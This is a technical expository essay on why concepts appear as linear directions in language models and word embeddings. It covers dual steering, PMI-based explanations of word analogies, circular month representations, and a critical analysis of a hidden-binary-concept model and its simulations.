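Dual steering adds the probe to φ instead of f. Let β be a probe direction for a concept with two values, such as male and female, and suppose we want to reach some chosen reading β·f = c. Many context vectors have that reading. The one at the smallest Euclidean distance from the starting vector f0 is f0 plus a multiple of β, which is ordinary steering. Park and colleagues ask instead for the vector whose distribution has the smallest KL divergence from the original one. At that vector, no small move that keeps the reading at c can reduce the divergence further. The gradient of the divergence is φ(f)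 − φ(f0), so this difference must be parallel to β, which means

φ(f) = φ(f0) + tβ

for some number t. This part of the theorem needs only the softmax and the existence of a minimum.

The part of the result about off-target change needs further assumptions. Park and colleagues assume that the probability of "queen" is the probability of the female value times the probability of the king–queen pair, that the same female probability applies to every other pair, and that words without gender belong to no pair. The total divergence is then the divergence in gender, multiplied by the combined probability of all gendered pairs in the original context, plus the divergence in everything else, which is the off-target change. They also assume that the probe determines the probability of the female value exactly, so the gender term is the same for every vector with the reading c. Whichever of these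 vectors minimises the total divergence therefore also minimises the off-target change.

The argument fails for the KL divergence in the opposite direction, because the gender term is then multiplied by the pairs' probability after steering. A method can therefore lower its total by moving probability out of the pairs. Park and colleagues use this to explain why ordinary steering leaks probability to unrelated words, as it did with "monarch".

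These assumptions are much stronger than the shared directions of the measurement theorem. *FishBack* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that the factorisation holds exactly when every pair has the same log-odds. In a given context, "queen" must be as likely relative to "king" as "actress" is relative to "actor". If this and the probe assumption held for every context vector, β would equal g(y1) − g(y0) for every pair, so the differences would all be identical, not just parallel. The differences for the LLaMA-2 word pairs only tended to point the same way. The guarantee about off-target change therefore applies to an idealised model, and whether dual steering helps in a real one has to be tested by experiment.

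In practice one cannot simply add tβ to φ, because the result may lie outside the region that averages of unembedding vectors can reach. Park and colleagues take many small steps in f instead. At each step they compute the current probabilities and, from these, the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors, which says how φ responds to a small change in f. They then solve

(covariance) Δf = εβ

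for the step Δf and repeat from the new position. If the model gives all its probability to "father" and "uncle", the covariance contains nothing about female words and the equation has no solution. They therefore add a small constant, 0.005, to the diagonal of the matrix, which lets the first steps spread the probability over more tokens until female words come into play. In directions where the covariance is far below 0.005, the constant dominates and the method steps much as ordinary steering would. To save time they use only the 20,000 likeliest tokens, which changes the covariance by a negligible amount.

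### The experiments

Park and colleagues tested dual steering on MetaCLIP-2 and on Gemma-3-4B, an open Google language model with about 4 billion parameters. For Gemma, they used over 300 word pairs covering English to French and changes of verb form, such as "maintain" to "maintains". They took contexts from 10,000 passages of web text and kept those where the three most likely next words all belonged to one side of the contrast and had a combined probability of at least 0.7. They computed one probe from the average difference in f between the two groups and another from the average difference in φ. They then used both methods to steer held-out contexts along each probe until the target side had 99.99 per cent of the pairs' probability.

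In the context "Author gives an insight into what it costs US taxpayers to build and", dual steering moved probability from "maintain" and "operate" to "maintains" and "operates". Ordinary steering eventually reached the same forms, but along the way it put considerable probability on "to". When ordinary steering moved "a photo of one cat" from cat to dog in MetaCLIP-2, a picture of a cat and a dog together rose to the top of the ranking.

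Park and colleagues compared the methods across the concepts at equal probabilities of the target. They report that dual steering did better on all three measures: the total probability of the pairs, the KL divergence of the off-target distribution and the change in its ranking. They present the results as curves and give no summary number for the size of the gain. An advantage in KL divergence is partly expected, since dual steering minimises a KL divergence from the same starting point. The example sentences and the rankings are more independent evidence. The language test covers a single model and mostly verb forms, which are among the most regular concepts.

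The results also depended on the probe. When the probe was the average difference in f, ordinary steering kept the pairs' total probability fairly steady for several concepts and had a low off-target divergence, though the ranking of other words could still shift. This fits the argument about types, which implies that a difference of context vectors should be added to f rather than φ. Yet Park and colleagues found that dual steering, which adds it to φ, still did better overall with this probe, and their theory does not explain why. They also found that the probe assumption fails in practice, since contexts reached by dual steering usually gave the target a lower probability than natural contexts with the same probe reading.

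All of this applies to the last layer, though Wang and colleagues have since extended the approach to the earlier layers where most steering happens.

### In what sense the concept is a direction

If the probe assumption holds, the same vector β can be used to read the concept in every text, so the concept is a direction in that sense. But the step in f that changes the concept while disturbing the prediction least depends on the covariance, and therefore on the text and on how far the steering has already gone. In the three-token toy example, the path that keeps the probability of "monarch" fixed starts in the direction (0.71, −1), points along (0, −1) at the halfway point, and ends in the direction (−0.71, −1), a turn of about 71 degrees. In φ, the same path follows (0, −1) throughout.

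The log-odds of a pair can be exactly linear in f even if no single vector added to f changes only that pair. The 2023 paper used one fixed linear map for all contexts to relate the direction for reading a concept to the direction for changing it. With probabilities as the measure, the map differs between contexts. The claim that a concept is a direction is incomplete unless one says whether the direction is for reading f, moving f or moving φ.

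## Probability ratios and word analogies, where the argument began

The theorems about the softmax assume that "king" and "queen" differ in the same direction as "man" and "woman". Researchers first tried to explain this alignment in word embeddings, which are much simpler than language models and give each word the same vector in every sentence. In 2013 Mikolov and colleagues, who developed the embedding method word2vec, subtracted the vector of "man" from that of "king", added that of "woman", and found that the nearest word was "queen". If the match is exact, the difference between "queen" and "king" equals the difference between "woman" and "man", so the two differences are parallel and equally long, although nothing in the training of word2vec rewards this.

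### Word vectors from counts

Word embeddings learn from co-occurrence, meaning how often two words appear near each other, for instance within ten words. Common words co-occur with everything, so linguists usually correct for frequency with the pointwise mutual information (PMI):

PMI(w, w′) = log [p(w, w′) / (p(w) p(w′))]

Here p(w, w′) is the probability that a pair of nearby words consists of w and w′. The PMI is zero if the words appear together as often as chance predicts, and log 2 (about 0.69) if they appear together twice that often.

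The training of word2vec never computes a PMI. In its most studied version, the model receives pairs of nearby words from real text, mixed with k times as many pairs of randomly chosen words, and has to tell the two kinds apart. Each word has a vector v for its role as the word and a vector c for its role as the context. The model uses v_w·c_w′ as the log-odds that a pair is real. Real pairs occur in proportion to p(w, w′) and random ones in proportion to k p(w) p(w′), so the correct log-odds are

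log [p(w, w′) / (k p(w) p(w′))] = PMI(w, w′) − log k

Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, concluded that word2vec implicitly factorises a table of PMIs, shifted by a constant. The match is exact only if the vectors have enough dimensions to fit every entry, and practical embeddings have a few hundred dimensions for tens of thousands of words. When Levy and Goldberg computed the best low-dimensional fit directly, it did at least as well as word2vec on word similarity but worse on analogies. They suspected that word2vec does better on analogies because it gives some word pairs more weight than others.

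In *GloVe*, Pennington, Socher and Manning (2014) investigated what a model needs for such regularities to appear, starting with ratios of probabilities. A University of Illinois lecture slide reproduces their example, which compares the words that appear near "ice" and "steam".

| | solid | gas | water | fashion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p(w\|ice) | 0.00019 | 0.000066 | 0.0030 | 0.000017 |
| p(w\|steam) | 0.000022 | 0.00078 | 0.0022 | 0.000018 |
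| Ratio | 8.9 | 0.085 | 1.36 | 0.96 |

"Water" is the most likely neighbour of both words, but its ratio is close to 1, so it helps distinguish them much less than "solid" and "gas" do. As the Stanford NLP group explains, GloVe fits dot products to the logarithm of co-occurrence because logarithms turn ratios into differences. GloVe also learns a separate number for each word, which can absorb the word's frequency, so its dot products work much like PMIs.

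### From equal ratios to a parallelogram

Suppose the fit is exact, so that v_x·c_w = PMI(x, w) for all words x and w. If we subtract the equation for "queen" from the one for "king", p(w) cancels:

(v_king − v_queen)·c_w = log [p(w|king) / p(w|queen)]

Pennington and colleagues proposed that this ratio matches p(w|man)/p(w|woman) for every word w. This is plausible for many words. For "walks" both ratios should be near 1, for "he" both should be above 1, and for "she" both should be below it. If the ratios match for every w, the vector v_king − v_queen − v_man + v_woman has a dot product of zero with every context vector. As in Marconato and colleagues' lemma, it must then be zero if the context vectors span the space, so

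v_king − v_man + v_woman = v_queen

The shift of log k makes no difference, because it enters twice with each sign.

The PMIs below are invented and use base-2 logarithms, so each additional unit doubles the probability ratio. We can use each row as the vector of its word.

| | crown | beard | dress | food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| king | 4 | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| queen | 4 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| man | −1 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
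| woman | −1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| king − man + woman | 4 | −1 | 1 | 0 |

"Beard" is eight times as likely near "king" as near "queen", and eight times as likely near "man" as near "woman". The ratios match in the other columns too, so the last row equals the row for "queen". A column for "guitarist" could break the pattern, because Queen is also a rock band. If its PMI were 3 with "queen" and 0 with the other three words, the last row would be wrong by 3 in that column. One such column among tens of thousands would probably not change which word is nearest, but many such columns could.

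Ratios of neighbouring-word probabilities avoid one difficulty with the lemma. By Bayes' rule, p(w|king)/p(w|queen) is the odds of "king" against "queen" near w, divided by their overall odds. If "king" is more common than "queen" in all kinds of writing, the division cancels that difference, whereas the same difference breaks the proportionality of next-token odds.

Arora, Li and colleagues (2015), in *RAND-WALK*, objected that the derivation does not account for how poorly the dot products fit the PMIs. When they trained vectors on Wikipedia to match the PMIs, the average error was 17 per cent. Choosing the word that best completes an analogy involves six dot products, and the best answer usually scores only slightly higher than the next best. The method works even though errors of this size could easily give the wrong word.

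### A random walk through topics

To explain this, Arora and colleagues proposed a model of how text arises. A vector c of length 1 represents what the text is about and moves a short random distance after each word. The probability of a word w at any point is

p(w|c) = exp(c·v_w) / Z(c)

This is the softmax of a language model, with c in place of f(x) and v_w in place of g(y). The model also assumes that c visits all directions equally over time and that the word vectors are isotropic, meaning spread evenly over all directions. Their lengths vary, which allows for common and rare words.

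If no direction has more words than another, Z(c) is nearly the same number Z for every c. Two neighbouring words also have nearly the same c, so p(w, w′) is approximately the average of exp(c·(v_w + v_w′)) / Z². For a random direction c in d dimensions, the dot product in the exponent roughly follows a normal distribution with variance |v_w + v_w′|²/d, and the average of the exponential of such a variable is e to half its variance. This gives

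log p(w, w′) ≈ |v_w + v_w′|² / 2d − 2 log Z

log p(w) ≈ |v_w|² / 2d − log Z

Subtracting log p(w) and log p(w′) from the first line cancels Z and the squared lengths, leaving PMI(w, w′) ≈ v_w·v_w′ / d. Unlike Levy and Goldberg's argument, this one works for vectors with few dimensions.

For analogies, Arora and colleagues still assume the ratio condition, but they allow random error for each word. The difference v_king − v_queen must then approximately satisfy one equation for every word in the vocabulary. Their vocabulary of 68,430 words would give 68,430 equations for 300 unknowns if the vectors had 300 dimensions. Solving them is a linear regression, in which most of the noise averages out if the word vectors are isotropic. The relative error shrinks by a factor of √(d/n), where d is the number of dimensions and n is the number of words, so here it becomes about 15 times smaller. The model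 therefore explains how analogies can hold despite a poor fit, but it assumes that gender changes the neighbours of different words in a similar way.

Arora and colleagues tested their assumptions on about 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia. For most of 1,000 random directions, Z(c) was within 10 per cent of its mean. The squared lengths of the word vectors correlated with the logarithm of word frequency (0.75), as the equation for log p(w) predicts. The evidence for isotropy is weaker. They measured the spread of the word vectors by singular values. The smallest was 11 and the average was 34.3, and they counted this ratio of about three as consistent with the model.

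Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, reject this premise. Perfect isotropy would give the PMI table d identical eigenvalues, but they find that the eigenvalues vary widely. The eigenvalues correspond to squared singular values, so even a ratio of three between singular values becomes a ratio of nine between eigenvalues. They also think relations such as gender probably affect the overall shape of the space.

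### Paraphrases and distances

Others tried to explain analogies without the random walk. According to *Contrastive Loss is All You Need to Recover Analogies as Parallel Lines* (2023), Gittens and colleagues (2017) analysed an analogy as a relation between paraphrases, where one group of words paraphrases another if both have nearly the same neighbours. Their result requires every word to be equally common, which is far from true of real text.

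Allen and Hospedales (2019), in *Analogies Explained*, removed this requirement. They used a decomposition that Allen (2022) restates in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of Word and Relation Representation*. For two words a and b that appear together near a word w,

PMI({a, b}, w) = PMI(a, w) + PMI(b, w) + Δ

where Δ is the dependence between a and b near w, minus their dependence in general. This equation is true of any words by definition. If "king" and "woman" together have the same neighbours as "queen" and "man" together, the left sides for the two groups match. The sums of PMIs on the right then match as well, up to the Δ terms, which gives the parallelogram.

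Allen and Hospedales restated the ratio condition with explicit error terms for imperfect paraphrase and for dependence between words. The restated condition explains real analogies only if those errors are small or cancel out. *Paraphrases do not explain word analogies* (2021) rejects this explanation.

Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2018), in *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies*, worked backwards from the parallelogram, whose opposite sides have equal lengths. The squared distance between two word vectors is |v_x|² + |v_y|² − 2 v_x·v_y, and an exact fit allows us to write each of these terms as a co-occurrence statistic. From this they derived a quantity that they call the co-occurrence shifted PMI:

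csPMI(x, y) = PMI(x, y) + log p(x, y)

A set of word pairs, such as (king, queen) and (man, woman), forms exact analogies if and only if three conditions hold. First, csPMI is the same within every pair. Second, for any two pairs, csPMI between the first words equals csPMI between the second words, so csPMI(king, man) equals csPMI(queen, woman). Third, the four words in any two pairs lie in a plane. Like the lemma, this is an equivalence and does not explain why the statistics should hold. In their tests, csPMI had a correlation of just over 0.5 with the negative squared distance, which accounts for only about a quarter of the variance, so the theorem describes real embeddings loosely.

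### Words as lists of attributes

Korchinski and colleagues derive the ratio condition from a model in which each word is a list of d binary attributes, such as female or male and royal or not. They code the values as +1 and −1 and begin with a vocabulary that contains all 2^d combinations. Each attribute multiplies the probability of co-occurrence by its own factor:

P(i, j) = P(i) P(j) × (factor for attribute 1) × … × (factor for attribute d)

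In the simplest case, where both values are equally common, the factor is 1 + s if the two words have the same value and 1 − s if they differ, where s is the strength of the attribute, between 0 and 1.

"King" and "queen" differ only in gender, so the other factors cancel in p(w|king)/p(w|queen). If the strength of gender is 0.6, the ratio is 1.6/0.4 = 4 for every male word w and 1/4 for every female one. The ratios are the same for "man" and "woman", so the ratio condition holds exactly. The condition follows from assuming that attributes act independently. This assumption is easier to interpret than the condition, but it is still an assumption about language.

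The logarithm turns the product of factors into a sum, so the PMI is

PMI(i, j) = constant + Σ γ_k α_ik α_jk

where α_ik is the value of attribute k for word i and γ_k is half the logarithm of (1 + s_k)/(1 − s_k). Apart from the constant, this is a dot product between vectors with the coordinates √γ_k α_ik. With a strength of 0.6 for gender and 0.8 for royalty, the vectors are (−0.83, 1.05) for "king", (0.83, 1.05) for "queen", (−0.83, −1.05) for "man" and (0.83, −1.05) for "woman". The words are the corners of a rectangle, and gender is one of its axes.

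A vocabulary has far more words than an embedding has dimensions, so the embedding can keep only the table's eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. Each eigenvector supplies one coordinate for every word. The PMI table in this model has at most d + 1 nonzero eigenvalues, one for the constant and one for each attribute, so an embedding with enough dimensions for all the attributes completes every analogy exactly.

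Without the logarithm, the table P(i, j)/(P(i) P(j)) has many more nonzero eigenvalues than it does with it. Each attribute has an eigenvalue of 2^d s_k, each pair of attributes has one of 2^d s_k s_l, and larger groups have their own. The eigenvector for gender and royalty together is the product of their values, which is +1 for "queen" and "man" and −1 for "king" and "woman". In that coordinate, "king" − "man" + "woman" equals −3, while "queen" is +1. The product of the two strengths is 0.48, so the embedding includes this coordinate before any attribute with a strength below 0.48. The model thus explains why earlier researchers found that analogies work better with the logarithm.

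*Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models* (Karkada, Simon and colleagues, 2025) addresses whether training finds these eigenvectors. It replaces the word2vec loss with a polynomial approximation that behaves very similarly in practice, and solves the training dynamics exactly. The model learns orthogonal linear subspaces one after another until it has used all its dimensions. On Wikipedia, the top subspaces correspond to recognisable topics. This result covers the low-dimensional case, which Levy and Goldberg's does not, though for an approximate loss.

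Korchinski and colleagues tested their model on Wikipedia with a vocabulary of 10,000 words and a standard set of 19,544 analogies. As predicted, taking the logarithm gave better accuracy, which levelled off as they added dimensions. They also addressed an odd finding by Chiang and colleagues (2020), that analogies still work after every sentence containing both words of a pair, such as "king" and "queen", is removed. In the attribute model, the gender coordinate of "king" depends on its co-occurrence with every gendered word in the vocabulary, and the removal changes only one entry in the word's row of the co-occurrence table. When Korchinski and colleagues erased these entries from the Wikipedia table, accuracy fell very little.

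Real languages lack words for most combinations of attributes, but this matters little for analogies. In a simulation with 12 attributes, analogies still worked well after Korchinski and colleagues deleted 85 per cent of the words and added noise. Words with several meanings, such as "bank", and attributes that depend on one another are more serious problems. The Wikipedia tests check consequences of the model rather than its assumption that attributes are independent, and a different model could pass the same tests.

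### Why the months form a circle

Some concepts, such as the time of year, have a continuous range of values rather than just two. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) studied such concepts in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*. They found that the PMI of two months depends mainly on how far apart the months are, so January and March are related in much the same way as June and August. They call this translation symmetry.

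The four seasons are a small example. Suppose the PMI is 1 for a season with itself, 0.3 for neighbouring seasons and 0 for opposite ones. One eigenvector of this table, with eigenvalue 1.6, has the same entry for every season. The other three have entries that differ between seasons.

| | First coordinate (eigenvalue 1) | Second coordinate (eigenvalue 1) | Third coordinate (eigenvalue 0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
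| winter | 0.71 | 0 | 0.32 |
| spring | 0 | 0.71 | −0.32 |
| summer | −0.71 | 0 | 0.32 |
| autumn | 0 | −0.71 | −0.32 |

The first two coordinates place the seasons in order on a circle. Shifting every season forward by one leaves the statistics unchanged but turns the winter-summer axis into the spring-autumn axis, so both axes must have equal weight. For gender, swapping male and female only reverses the axis, so one direction is enough.

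With more values, the coordinates are sine and cosine waves around the year, and the faster waves usually have smaller amplitudes. The slowest pair makes the circle and the faster ones bend it, as the third coordinate does for the seasons. Karkada and colleagues found the predicted shapes in vectors from 2.72 billion tokens of Wikipedia. They computed the axes for the months without "May" because it is also a verb. Their theory predicts the relative sizes of the waves better than the absolute sizes, partly because its simplest version rules out negative eigenvalues, which are common in the real table.

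Historical years form an open curve because they do not wrap around. A linear probe can still recover the date from this curve, because a weighted sum of waves can approximate a straight line in time. A successful probe is therefore not evidence that a concept's values lie along a line.

The months still formed a circle in the right order when Karkada and colleagues set the co-occurrences between months to what chance would predict. Many other words are seasonal, such as "ski", which appears more often near "December" than near "August". Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to recover the order of the months, but the words "one" to "seventeen" were not.

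*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (Nava and Wyart, 2026) applies similar reasoning to categories. If words closer together in a taxonomy co-occur more often, the leading eigenvectors first separate plants from animals, then birds from fish and trees from flowers. Nava and Wyart found this pattern in word embeddings and in the unembedding vectors of Gemma 2B. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the argument about months to other symmetries, including those that relate musical chords.

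### When the context is a whole text

A language model's softmax factorises a similar table of log-probabilities, apart from the term log Z(x). The table's rows are whole texts and its columns are possible next tokens. Most long texts occur only once, so nobody can fill it in by counting, and the model has to generalise from the texts it has seen.

The ratio condition is also harder to satisfy in a language model. The co-occurrence of "king" with another word is an average over every passage where both appear, so one sentence about a chessboard hardly affects it. In a language model, that sentence has its own row, where the corresponding condition must also hold.

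Another difference is that word2vec can adjust each word's vector separately, while a transformer computes every f(x) with the same weights and so may be unable to produce the vectors that best fit the table. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) applies the factorisation to next-token prediction and describes concepts as principal components of the training statistics, but its simplified model treats the context vectors as free parameters instead of computing them with a network.

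The network can also use context to separate the meanings of a word, which a fixed vector cannot do. When Karkada and colleagues gave Gemma 2 2B the prompt "The month of the year is" followed by each month, the vectors in the residual stream formed a circle that included "May". With this context showing that "May" is a month, the circle became clearer from layer to layer. Co-occurrence counts may explain why the months form a circle, but they do not explain how the layers separate the month from the verb.

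In Korchinski and colleagues' model, the attributes belong to words. A text doesn't have a fixed gender as a word can, but it can make a female next word more or less likely. Jiang and colleagues therefore treat the binary attributes as hidden concepts that influence both the context and the next token.

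## A model of language with hidden yes-or-no concepts

Jiang and colleagues model text as depending on a list of yes-or-no concepts. Each concept is a latent variable with the value 1 or 0, such as royal or not, female or not, French or not. The values of all the concepts together determine the next token, and the text so far reveals some of them. Jiang and colleagues use this model to try to derive that word pairs differing in one concept share a direction, which the measurement theorem had to assume.

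### Concepts, tokens and contexts

The concepts may depend on one another. Jiang and colleagues describe the dependence with a Markov random field, a graph in which lines join some of the concepts. Once we know the values of a concept's neighbours in the graph, learning the values of the other concepts doesn't change the probabilities of its values. If royalty is the only neighbour of gender, the probability of "female" can differ between royals and commoners, but among royals it can't depend on whether the text is in French. If the graph has no lines, the concepts are independent.

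Jiang and colleagues assume, for simplicity, that every combination of concept values has its own token. With only the concepts "royal" and "female", the four combinations could be "king", "queen", "man" and "woman". This gives every token an exact counterfactual partner for every concept. But it is a strong assumption. It rules out synonyms, requires "tractor" and "of" to each be male or female, and requires 2^m tokens for m concepts. The 32,000 tokens of LLaMA-2 would be enough for 14 concepts, while 27 concepts would need 134 million tokens. *I Predict Therefore I Am*, which also starts from hidden concepts, doesn't make this assumption.

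A text fixes a concept if every combination of values that could have produced the text gives that concept the same value. "The ruler of a kingdom is a" fixes "royal" at 1 and leaves gender open. A context d is a list with a 1 or 0 for each fixed concept and a "?" for each open one, so there are 3^m possible contexts. The probability of a token in context d is the probability of its combination of values given the values that d fixes.

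This treats evidence as all or nothing. Lee and colleagues quote a phrase from research on gender bias, "I asked the nurse a question, and". The phrase doesn't fix the nurse's gender, but it probably makes "she" more likely than "he". The model can reproduce this only through another concept related to gender that the text does fix, such as occupation.

The model uses lookup tables that store a separate vector f(d) for each context and g(c) for each combination, and training can change any vector without changing the others. The logit is the dot product f(d)·g(c), as in a language model. But because no network computes f(d) from the words of a text, the model has no earlier layers and can explain concept directions only at the output.

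### The log-odds condition

Let c now stand for a combination of values of every concept except gender. Each c has one female token and one male token. Let Δ(c) be the female token's unembedding vector minus the male token's. For the four tokens above, Δ(royal) is g(queen) − g(king) and Δ(common) is g(woman) − g(man). By the log-odds identity, f(d)·Δ(c) is the log-odds of the female token against the male token in context d.

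The log-odds condition is that, for every c and for every context d that leaves gender open,

f(d)·Δ(c) = λ, where λ = log [P(female) / P(male)]

So switching gender changes the log-odds by the same amount λ, whatever the other concepts and the context. In Theorem 3 (numbered 3.2 in the 2024 conference version), Jiang and colleagues conclude that the differences Δ(c) are parallel when projected onto the space spanned by the context vectors that leave gender open.

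The proof takes two lines. For any two combinations c and c′, the condition gives f(d)·Δ(c) = λ and f(d)·Δ(c′) = λ. Subtract one from the other:

f(d)·(Δ(c) − Δ(c′)) = 0

This holds for every context d that leaves gender open, so Δ(c) − Δ(c′) is orthogonal to the whole space that those context vectors span, and the projection sends it to zero. The projected differences are therefore identical, which is more than the theorem claims. (The published proof gets there through a basis of the space. One of its lines reverses the sign of a difference, but this does no harm.)

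This is essentially the argument of Marconato and colleagues' lemma, with β equal to 1. The log-odds condition is much stricter than the lemma's condition of proportional log-odds, because it requires the log-odds to be constant across the contexts it covers.

Jiang and colleagues justify the condition with the case of independent concepts. If gender is independent of everything else, fixing other concepts doesn't change its odds. Suppose 90 per cent of the people in our four-token language are female and, independently, half are royal. These are the true probabilities in the three contexts that leave gender open.

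| Context fixes | "king" | "queen" | "man" | "woman" | Log-odds of "queen" against "king" | Log-odds of "woman" against "man" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 2.20 | 2.20 |
| royal | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 2.20 | undefined (0/0) |
| not royal | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.90 | undefined (0/0) | 2.20 |

Every defined log-odds in the table is 2.20, the logarithm of 0.9/0.1. A two-dimensional model can reproduce the table almost exactly. It places the four tokens at the corners of a square, with "king" at (−1, 1), "queen" at (1, 1), "man" at (−1, −1) and "woman" at (1, −1). The context vectors are (1.10, 0) when nothing is fixed, (1.10, 10) for "royal" and (1.10, −10) for "not royal". The vector from "king" to "queen" and the vector from "man" to "woman" are both (2, 0), so the log-odds are 2.20 in all six cells. A token that should have probability zero gets a probability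 of at most about two in a billion.

### What the theorem leaves out

Jiang and colleagues use the projection because some contexts fix gender. After such a context, one token in each pair has a true probability of zero, which makes the log-odds infinite. They observe that it's hard to predict how Δ(c) behaves in the direction of these context vectors, so they project that part of the space away.

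But the theorem doesn't cover contexts that already determine the concept, and those are the ones in which one would want to read it. In Park and colleagues' Wikipedia test, the language was already clear from every passage, French or Spanish, just as gender is clear from "She is the". In the contexts that the theorem does cover, the reading f(d)·Δ(c) is always λ, so a probe along the projected direction would return the concept's base rate for every text and couldn't distinguish between them.

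The problem is worse when the two values are equally common. At P(female) = 0.5 the number λ is zero, so each Δ(c) is orthogonal to every context vector that leaves gender open, and its projection is the zero vector. The projected differences still coincide, but only because they are all zero. In the square example, the context vectors become (0, 0), (0, 10) and (0, −10), which span only the vertical axis, while the difference (2, 0) is horizontal. The square is a perfectly linear arrangement, yet the theorem gives no information about its gender direction, because the projection removes it.

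The two undefined cells of the table are also a problem. In the context that fixes "royal", both "man" and "woman" have probability zero. The condition still requires the model to give them log-odds of 2.20, because it applies to every combination c, including those that the context excludes. The model cannot learn this ratio from training text, since neither word occurs in that context. So the condition does not follow from correct predictions, even when the concepts are independent.

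Adding a third coordinate to the square example shows that this matters. The new coordinate is −2 for "man", 2 for "woman" and 0 for "king" and "queen". It is 1 for the context vector that fixes only "royal" and 0 for all other contexts. In the "royal" context, the log-odds of "woman" over "man" rise from 2.20 to 6.20, but the two words' combined probability is still only about one in 70 million. Predictions in all other contexts are unchanged. The gender differences are now (2, 0, 0) for the royal pair and (2, 0, 4) for the ordinary pair, with a cosine of 0.45. The three context vectors that leave gender open span the whole space, so the projection leaves both differences unchanged. The differences are far from parallel even though the concepts are independent and the predictions are nearly perfect.

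Training may well be unlikely to produce such an odd coordinate. If that is why the differences are parallel, the explanation depends on a fact about training that the theorem doesn't include.

### When concepts depend on one another

Independence is a strong assumption. It would fail, for example, if our text came from a period with a long-reigning queen, so that P(female) was 0.9 among royals but 0.5 among commoners. Half of the people are still royal in this example.

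| Context fixes | "king" | "queen" | "man" | "woman" | Log-odds of "queen" against "king" | Log-odds of "woman" against "man" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 2.20 | 0 |
| royal | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 2.20 | undefined |
| not royal | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | undefined | 0 |

Overall, P(female) is 0.7, so λ is 0.85. The condition requires 0.85 in every cell, and none has it. The better a model learns this table, the more clearly it violates the condition. The model can't have exactly parallel differences either. With nothing fixed, the dot product of f(d) is 2.20 with Δ(royal) and 0 with Δ(common), so Δ(royal) can't be a multiple of Δ(common).

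Jiang and colleagues describe matching log-odds in every possible context as a stringent requirement, and they weaken it in an appendix. The weaker version covers only contexts that leave gender open and fix all of its neighbours in the graph. In such a context the log-odds should equal those of gender given the neighbours' values, which are 2.20 when the text fixes "royal" and 0 when it fixes "not royal". The projection now keeps only these contexts. Jiang and colleagues prove that, for a concept with k neighbours, the projected differences lie in a subspace of at most 2^k dimensions, one for each way of setting the neighbours. With no neighbours the subspace has one dimension, as in Theorem 3. They compare the general result to an experiment by others in which truthfulness seemed to need several directions.

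How much the bound restricts the gender differences depends on the graph. With ten concepts there are 512 of these vectors, one for each combination of the other nine concepts. If gender has three neighbours, the vectors span at most eight dimensions. If all nine other concepts are neighbours, the bound is 512 dimensions, which is no restriction because 512 vectors can never span more than that. The bound is also no restriction in the four-token language, where it allows two dimensions for two vectors.

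The weaker condition, as Jiang and colleagues state it, implies more than they claim. It sets f(d)·Δ(c) to a number that depends on the context d but not on c, so the same subtraction as before shows that all the projected differences are equal, whatever the number of neighbours. The condition produces this result by again constraining excluded tokens. In the context that fixes "royal", it requires "woman" to lead "man" by 2.20, although the two words are always equally likely in the training text. It is hard to see why a trained model would meet this requirement.

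A model can fail both versions of the condition and still have nearly parallel differences. For example, the words at the corners of the square can have a third coordinate for the interaction between gender and royalty, equal to 0.1 for "queen" and "man" and −0.1 for "king" and "woman". If the context vector is (0.55, −0.26, 5.5) when nothing is fixed, the dot products reproduce the first row of the table. Changing the first coordinate to 10 or −10 reproduces the contexts that fix gender, and changing the second does the same for royalty. The gender differences are (2, 0, 0.2) and (2, 0, −0.2), and their cosine is 0.98.

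An experimenter would call this linear, but the probabilities don't require the third coordinate to be small. If we make it ten times larger in the token vectors and ten times smaller in the context vectors, every dot product stays the same, but the two differences are now at right angles. If trained models look like the first version and not the second, something other than their predictions must be the cause.

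### The simulations

Jiang and colleagues trained models of this kind on artificial data. They drew a random graph over three to seven concepts and chose each concept's probability, given the values of the concepts it depends on, at random between 0.3 and 0.7. They sampled combinations of values from the graph, hid some of the values at random, and trained the lookup tables to recover the full combination from the rest. The vectors had as many dimensions as there were concepts. For each concept, they computed the average cosine among the token differences, among the context differences, and between the two.

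| Concepts | Tokens | Contexts | Runs | Among token differences | Among context differences | Token against context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 27 | 100 | 0.972 | 0.982 | 0.980 |
| 4 | 16 | 81 | 100 | 0.975 | 0.971 | 0.973 |
| 5 | 32 | 243 | 50 | 0.988 | 0.981 | 0.984 |
| 6 | 64 | 729 | 20 | 0.997 | 0.985 | 0.990 |
| 7 | 128 | 2,187 | 10 | 0.995 | 0.972 | 0.981 |

The differences are very nearly parallel in every case, and the cosines rise quickly as the loss falls. These are full vectors, without the projection of Theorem 3. Because the graphs and probabilities were random, the concepts generally depended on one another and the log-odds condition generally failed. Linearity therefore appeared where Theorem 3 does not predict it. Jiang and colleagues conclude the same and say that some other factor must be responsible.

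The result held under several changes to the setup. With Adam, a more elaborate training procedure than plain gradient descent, the token differences had average cosines between 0.91 and 0.996. With ten concepts and only 50 of the 1,024 patterns of hidden values, chosen at random, the average cosine was 0.974.

Removing tokens weakened the alignment more. This change brings the simulation closest to real language, where most combinations of concepts have no word of their own. When Jiang and colleagues allowed only a random subset of the combinations to occur, the cosines among token differences were still 0.951 with ten concepts and 0.896 with twelve, but those among context differences fell to 0.777 and 0.551. Jiang and colleagues suggest that these larger problems needed more training, or that each missing combination creates new zero probabilities that pull the vectors out of alignment.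 They don't distinguish between the two explanations. The decline from ten to twelve concepts is not encouraging, because a real language must have far more than twelve.

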